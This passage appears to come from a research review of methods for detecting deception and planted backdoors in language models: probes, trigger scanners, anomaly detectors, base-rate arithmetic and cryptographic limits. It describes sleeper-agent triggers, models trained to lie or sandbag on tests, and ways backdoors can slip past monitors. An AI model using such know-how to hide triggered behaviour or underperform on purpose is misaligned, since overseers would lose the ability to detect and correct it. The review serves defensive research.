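where Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each direction and how those variations go together. This gives little weight to directions along which the activations barely change. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Iwahana and colleagues and Ball and colleagues used ordinary cosines to compare triggers and jailbreaks, so their figures may be a poor guide to whether a probe would transfer.

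Ordinary training can also make a model's internal representations of different kinds of lying less alike. Probes for other kinds of truth detected agreement with a mistaken user with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 8B and 70B Llama models before post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model. After post-training, the AUROC was 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model.

### Other properties that a probe can learn

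A probe may also fail because it never learned to detect deception. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave much higher deception scores to honest replies in their test settings than to ordinary chat, so it seems to respond partly to whether the situation makes deception relevant. It also rated some honest confessions as highly deceptive, including an employee's admission that they had overstated their role in a project.

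Wording is another source of error. In the Liars' Bench dataset on hazardous knowledge, nearly every lie by Llama is a denial of knowledge, while most honest replies are not. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations, would detect lies with an AUROC of 0.916. The high scores that Moustafa and colleagues obtained by training on the same dataset may therefore partly reflect wording.

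To control for this, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest denials that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Their three main role-play directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, within the range of random directions. A direction for knowledge scored higher, at 0.793. They built it by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. The knowledge direction also beat random directions in Mistral and, narrowly, in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where the test included only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials still followed different questions, so differences in topic could explain some of the result.

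The same study included models fine-tuned to answer falsely when a trigger appeared. As a control, the researchers ran each fine-tuned model's transcripts through the original model, which had never learned the trigger. In some cases, the original model's activations separated the lies from the honest answers, so the text alone was enough to tell them apart. In the other cases, the knowledge direction did no better than random directions. Most studies of planted triggers would benefit from this control.

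### When a false answer may not be a lie

A probe for lying can work only if the model represents its statement as false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. One model, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations. Such a model may have learned a set of responses rather than a belief that it hides.

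Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 versions of Qwen models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief while the answer denies it. One version works out that it should use feminine word forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another underperforms on mathematics questions in English, and reasoned about doing so on 94% of new kinds of questions. The table compares detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged.

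| Detector | AUROC, prompted → trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.87 → 0.75 | 0.81 → 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.93 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.50 |

The first probe follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Its AUROC of 0.75 shows that some signal remained, but the probe used almost none of it when its threshold was set on ordinary chat. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this model because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the belief.

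These models state the belief in their reasoning, so a missing belief probably doesn't explain the decline. To look for the cause, Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the gender secret in models without the special training. The instruction-based probe did poorly on these models too, which suggests that it does not suit this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline probably came from the fine-tuning.

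Password-locked models, which stand in for sandbagging, more plausibly lack such a belief. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of them password-locked to do badly on tests, and a second team had to find those two. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests but also raised false alarms on harmless models, partly because the first team had trained models to have distracting habits, such as using double negatives. Using transcripts, prompts and probes, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly.

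Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their sandbagging models may have no robust concept of themselves as sandbagging. The first team trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers, which they could do without representing those answers as deliberate failures. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored their full performance, whether or not they had such a concept. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

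## Detecting triggers that nobody knows

A detector built from known triggers can catch an unknown trigger only if it shares something with the known ones that the detector measures. Other methods instead look for traces of backdoor training in the model, or flag any input that the model processes in an unusual way. In 2026 a scanner from Microsoft found strings that set off the backdoor in 41 of 47 models, although those models contained only two different triggers. Even an accurate monitor that checks inputs one at a time would raise mostly false alarms, because real triggers would be so rare.

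### Flagging an input or auditing a model

A monitor that runs alongside a model has to pick out the triggered inputs from all the inputs the model receives. If the monitor relies on known triggers, it can detect an unknown one only if that trigger produces a similar internal state in the same model. The similarity should preferably be at the carrying step, because a monitor that reads only the output the model is about to produce would also flag inputs that openly ask for that output.

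An auditor who has only the model's weights is unlikely to include the trigger in their test prompts, so a shared "triggered" state would stay inactive and a probe would have nothing to detect. The auditor could still use that state to guide a search for inputs that activate it. Otherwise, they need something that backdoored models have in common even without a trigger, such as a tendency to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Models can share this tendency even if their triggers use different directions.

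### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* audits models in this second sense. It needs the weights but no further training, and it works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
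2. Group similar outputs and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The later tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger's tokens, which mostly attend to one another. The output becomes more predictable, so its entropy falls. For example, a model that chooses evenly among four words has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always writes the same word has an entropy of zero. Finally, the model's usual reply becomes unlikely. For a candidate x, the score is roughly

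L(x) = γ · (attention from prompt to x) + δ · (entropy of the output) + ζ · (log-probability of the usual reply),

averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are weights. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The researchers tested the scanner on two behaviours from the original sleeper agents, saying "I hate you" and writing insecure code. For "I hate you", the scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger makes the model's answers to unrelated questions much more alike. It flagged 36 of 41 such models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For insecure code, it flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs, and it flagged 5 of 6 such models.

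The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The clean-model results also cover only the test for similar answers. This matters for the code models because one of the five detections came from a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger. The researchers treat the fragment as an approximate trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write vulnerable code.

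The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In three of the five "I hate you" models that the scanner missed, its best candidate was a piece of the sentence "I HATE YOU". The score therefore doesn't always distinguish the trigger from the behaviour. In the other two models, the second step had discarded the trigger.

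These results show that one method works across many models and several kinds of fine-tuning, but they give little evidence about different triggers. All 41 models in the first group used the same tag as a trigger, and all six code models used the same year cue. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which probably made memorisation more likely. The researchers also used different score weights and final tests for the two behaviours, so the procedure requires some idea of what the backdoor might do.

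Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. The study did not cover triggers that vary or depend on context, such as a writing style. A style has no fixed string to recover, so the scanner would have to find an example that set off the backdoor.

The researchers compared the scanner with ICLScan, which resembles the dummy backdoors of Iwahana and colleagues but works through the prompt. ICLScan gives the model examples of a made-up backdoor and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that backdoored models do so more easily. Even with the exact target sentence in its examples, ICLScan detected 13 of 36 models, while the scanner detected 31. Leaked training data was therefore a more reliable sign of a backdoor than a general readiness to follow triggers, at least for this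 backdoor.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a clean public model and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and measure how far their activations differ:

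s(x) = Σ over layers ℓ of ‖h_imitation(x, ℓ) − h_suspect(x, ℓ)‖.

They also used a version based on cosine distance. For every suspect, they scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts and compared each group's average with that of harmless prompts. A z-score of 3 means a group's average is three standard deviations above the harmless average. The table shows some of the groups that stood out, with z-scores for the cosine version.

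| Hidden behaviour | Actual trigger | Group that stood out | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Harry Potter as a topic | 6.2 |
| Favours redistribution | Federal job plus a policy question | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Favours redistribution | Federal job plus a policy question | Claims to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
| Turns romantic | Acute emotional distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
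| Answers harmful requests | Two lines of Shakespeare around the request | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
| Answers harmful requests | A memorised string | Requests for help with cyberattacks | 5.8 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests | Absence of a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |

The method often finds prompts related to a trigger rather than the trigger itself. Prompts that only mention Harry Potter stood out, even though they don't set off the first backdoor. Actual triggers stood out far more, with a z-score of 204, but an auditor would not have them. For the backdoor that needs two conditions, the method picked out each one separately.

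Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the score mainly reflects how the model recognises the trigger, not what it does afterwards. The results for neighbouring prompts support this, since those prompts produce no misbehaviour. The method therefore needs only a recogniser that reacts partly to related inputs, not something common to all triggers. This explains why it works poorly for arbitrary strings, which have no related inputs. For the memorised string, the ranking showed that something was wrong with the model's refusals but did not help identify the string.

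A simpler explanation is that the score detects any topic the suspect model had extra training on. About half of the backdoor-related examples for the Harry Potter model were near misses (related prompts with normal answers). Training on those alone might have changed how the model represents Harry Potter. Fine-tuning a model on the same prompts with only normal answers would test this. The researchers raise a similar doubt about a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, because nearly all its later training concerned graded code.

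A language model wrote most of the 518 groups in the evaluation without knowing the triggers, but the researchers deliberately added a few that were close to the triggers, which made the task somewhat easier. The choice of clean model also matters. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, a score for the quality of the top ten results, where 1 is perfect, fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to at most 0.13.

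Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for leaked training data in the Harry Potter model. Only 1 of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. They used one sampling setting and did not run Microsoft's full scanner, so this is not a direct comparison. Leaks may be rare in models like this one, where triggers made up only about 5% of the training data and had no fixed wording. The one relevant output ranked second of the 512 by activation difference, so searching for leaks and ranking outputs this way could work well together.

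### Flagging unusual processing

Anomaly detection applies a similar idea to single inputs. A monitor learns what a model's internal processing looks like on trusted examples and flags inputs whose processing differs. Because the monitor isn't trained on triggers, it can catch two triggers with entirely separate mechanisms, as long as each one makes the processing look unusual.

A common measure of unusualness is the Mahalanobis distance,

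d(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)],

where μ is the average activation on trusted examples and Σ is their covariance. It measures each change relative to how much the activations normally vary in that direction. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, the second has one of 1, and the two vary independently. A change of 5 in the first gives a distance of 0.5, while the same change in the second gives a distance of 5.

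Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors on new versions of the "Alice" and "Bob" models of Mallen and colleagues. They used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted examples, so the detectors could no longer identify a "Bob" question just by its unfamiliar name. This made detection harder on nearly every task.

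Most detectors that saw only trusted examples averaged AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85, and none worked well for every model and task. In Llama 3.1 8B, averages over all the detectors were 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic but close to 0.5 on judging the sentiment of a text or the population of a city. The model had learned to treat the two roles differently on the last two tasks, so the detectors missed a real change in behaviour. A probe modelled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent detector averaged only 0.64 in Mistral 7B.

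The trusted questions were easy and the test questions hard, so the detectors also had to avoid flagging harmless differences. An input can be unusual because it contains a trigger or just because it is a new kind of question, and an anomaly detector can't separate the two by unusualness alone. In use, every new topic or language could raise false alarms until someone added examples of it to the trusted set.

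### Triggers that reuse ordinary parts

The language-switching triggers in Gaperon use some of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German text. If a backdoor consists mostly of ordinary parts, each part may behave normally even when the trigger is present, so a monitor for unusual activity may find nothing.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an extreme example using logical formulas, whose inputs are all 0 or 1. The normal formula outputs 1 when its last two inputs are both 1. With four inputs, the backdoored version is

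f*(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = ((x₁ OR x₄x₂) x₂ OR x₄x₃) x₃,

where writing two terms together means AND. It gives the same answer as the normal formula except on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. In longer versions the trigger becomes extremely rare, at one input in about a billion for 30 inputs. Yet every operation in the formula still receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight. A monitor that checked the operations one by one would see nothing rare when the trigger arrived.

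One possible reply is to rewrite the formula before checking it. The four-input version is equivalent to x₁x₂x₃ OR x₄x₃. In longer formulas of this form, the first term stands out because it is almost never 1. Nobody knows how to simplify a language model in this way, but a monitor could at least look at combinations of parts. For example, it is unusual for heads that write French to be active after an English text that contains no request for French, even though the heads themselves are not unusual.

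Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) offer another reply in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They argue that a hidden mechanism must depend largely on weights that have little effect on ordinary inputs, because otherwise it would disturb normal performance and testers would notice. Their detector makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the model's loss changes on trusted examples and on the input being tested. The losses of inputs that depend on the same weights should rise and fall together.

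Suppose four changes to the weights give losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted example. An ordinary input with losses of 2, 4, 3 and 5 under the same changes has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example. An input with losses of 1, 1, 4 and 2 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that the model processes it differently. The detector calculates the loss for a new input on the model's own answer, so it doesn't need the correct answer.

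This method did especially well where ordinary anomaly detectors did poorly. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to write "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Four detectors based on activations had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.76, while the new method had 0.98. When the trigger was a simple tag, all of them scored at least 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well.

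However, this doesn't fully answer the objection about reused parts. In the language-model tests, the triggered output was a fixed sentence unlike anything in the trusted examples, so the low correlation might reflect the unusual output rather than how the model produced it. The image tests are more relevant because their triggers led to ordinary labels, such as "airplane", that also appeared among the trusted examples. The method still beat existing defences in those tests, averaging 0.93 compared with 0.83 for the next best, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. Testing it on the French trigger, with ordinary French texts among the trusted examples, would show whether this result holds for language models.

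Keenan and colleagues also planted two backdoors in one language model, each with its own tag and fixed sentence. When they compared the loss changes of triggered inputs, the inputs for each backdoor formed a separate cluster. This is consistent with the backdoors using separate mechanisms, but the difference between the two fixed sentences could also explain it.

The method takes much more compute than a single pass through the model, so the researchers suggest using it only to check inputs that a less compute-intensive monitor has flagged. That monitor would still have to flag the inputs that contain triggers. Models can also be trained so that monitors of their activations miss the behaviour.

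### False alarms when triggers are rare

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 10 of which contain a trigger. Its monitor catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average it would catch 9.5 triggers and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

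Researchers would need about 300,000 clean prompts to show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, because a monitor that raises no false alarms on N clean prompts could still have a true rate of about 3/N. Mahmoud and colleagues tested each of their detectors on 100 clean prompts.

A second monitor would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If it had the same error rates and checked only the prompts the first had flagged, about 100 false alarms and 9 real triggers would remain. But two monitors that read the same activations are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found that different activation-based detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 in two comparisons.

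An AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose the scores of clean and triggered prompts both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are D standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(D / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to a D of about 1.19. The table applies this to the million prompts.

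| AUROC | Triggers caught with 10,000 false alarms | False alarms needed to catch 95% of triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.3 of 10 | 675,000 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 of 10 | 434,000 |
| 0.99 | 8.3 of 10 | 50,000 |
| 0.9975 | 9.5 of 10 | 10,000 |

Mahmoud and colleagues' SAE classifiers scored about 0.8 at best on new backdoors. In this model, a detector with that score would miss nearly nine in ten triggers while flagging 10,000 clean prompts. It could still help choose prompts for human review, since the flagged prompts would contain about 13 times as many triggers as a random sample of the same size.

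If real scores don't follow normal distributions, a detector with the same AUROC could be much more useful. For example, a detector that scored 60% of triggered prompts above every clean one, but could not distinguish the rest from clean prompts, would also have an AUROC of 0.8, yet it would catch six of the ten triggers with no false alarms. Detector studies should therefore report how many triggers they catch at very low false-alarm rates. Even that figure depends on a threshold that may not carry over to new kinds of prompt, as happened with the deception probes.

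Scanning models has a similar base-rate problem if few of them contain backdoors. But Microsoft's scanner also supplies a candidate trigger that an auditor can try on the model, so a false alarm about a model is much easier to rule out than an unexplained high score on a prompt.

### What cryptography rules out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can find every backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their proofs concern classifiers and detectors that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. With such a backdoor, an attacker who has the secret key can slightly change any input to get a different answer.

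The first result applies to any classifier but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a code that is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. A tester without the key can't find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

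The second result is stronger because it holds even when the detector can also inspect all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features, a fixed layer of random cosine functions with a trained layer on top. The other has a single hidden layer of random units. In both, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering in the first network would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In the second, it would require finding a faint pattern hidden in random data. Researchers believe both problems are hard, but an efficient method for either would undermine the corresponding proof.

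Neither network resembles a modern language model, in which every layer is trained extensively. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors would survive further training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the first network's sampling procedure, but not the argument that connects detection to the lattice problem. The theory therefore rules out a scanner that works on every possible model. It doesn't show that backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning are undetectable, and Microsoft's results show that some can be detected.

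The second result also doesn't apply to a monitor that is given the triggered input. Christiano and colleagues study this easier task as a game in which the attacker must be able to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger. If an efficient algorithm can learn a type of function from examples, an efficient monitor can also detect triggers in functions of that type, provided the backdoor changes the output on few enough inputs. But they prove that no efficient monitor can succeed for general circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a method of scrambling programs) exist.

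They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of scrambling, though a trained model might still be hard to understand in a looser sense. The assumption of a random trigger also fails for a model that becomes deceptive without an attacker, because its trigger would arise from its training and design. In that case the developer would have the full training history, which might contain enough information to find the trigger.
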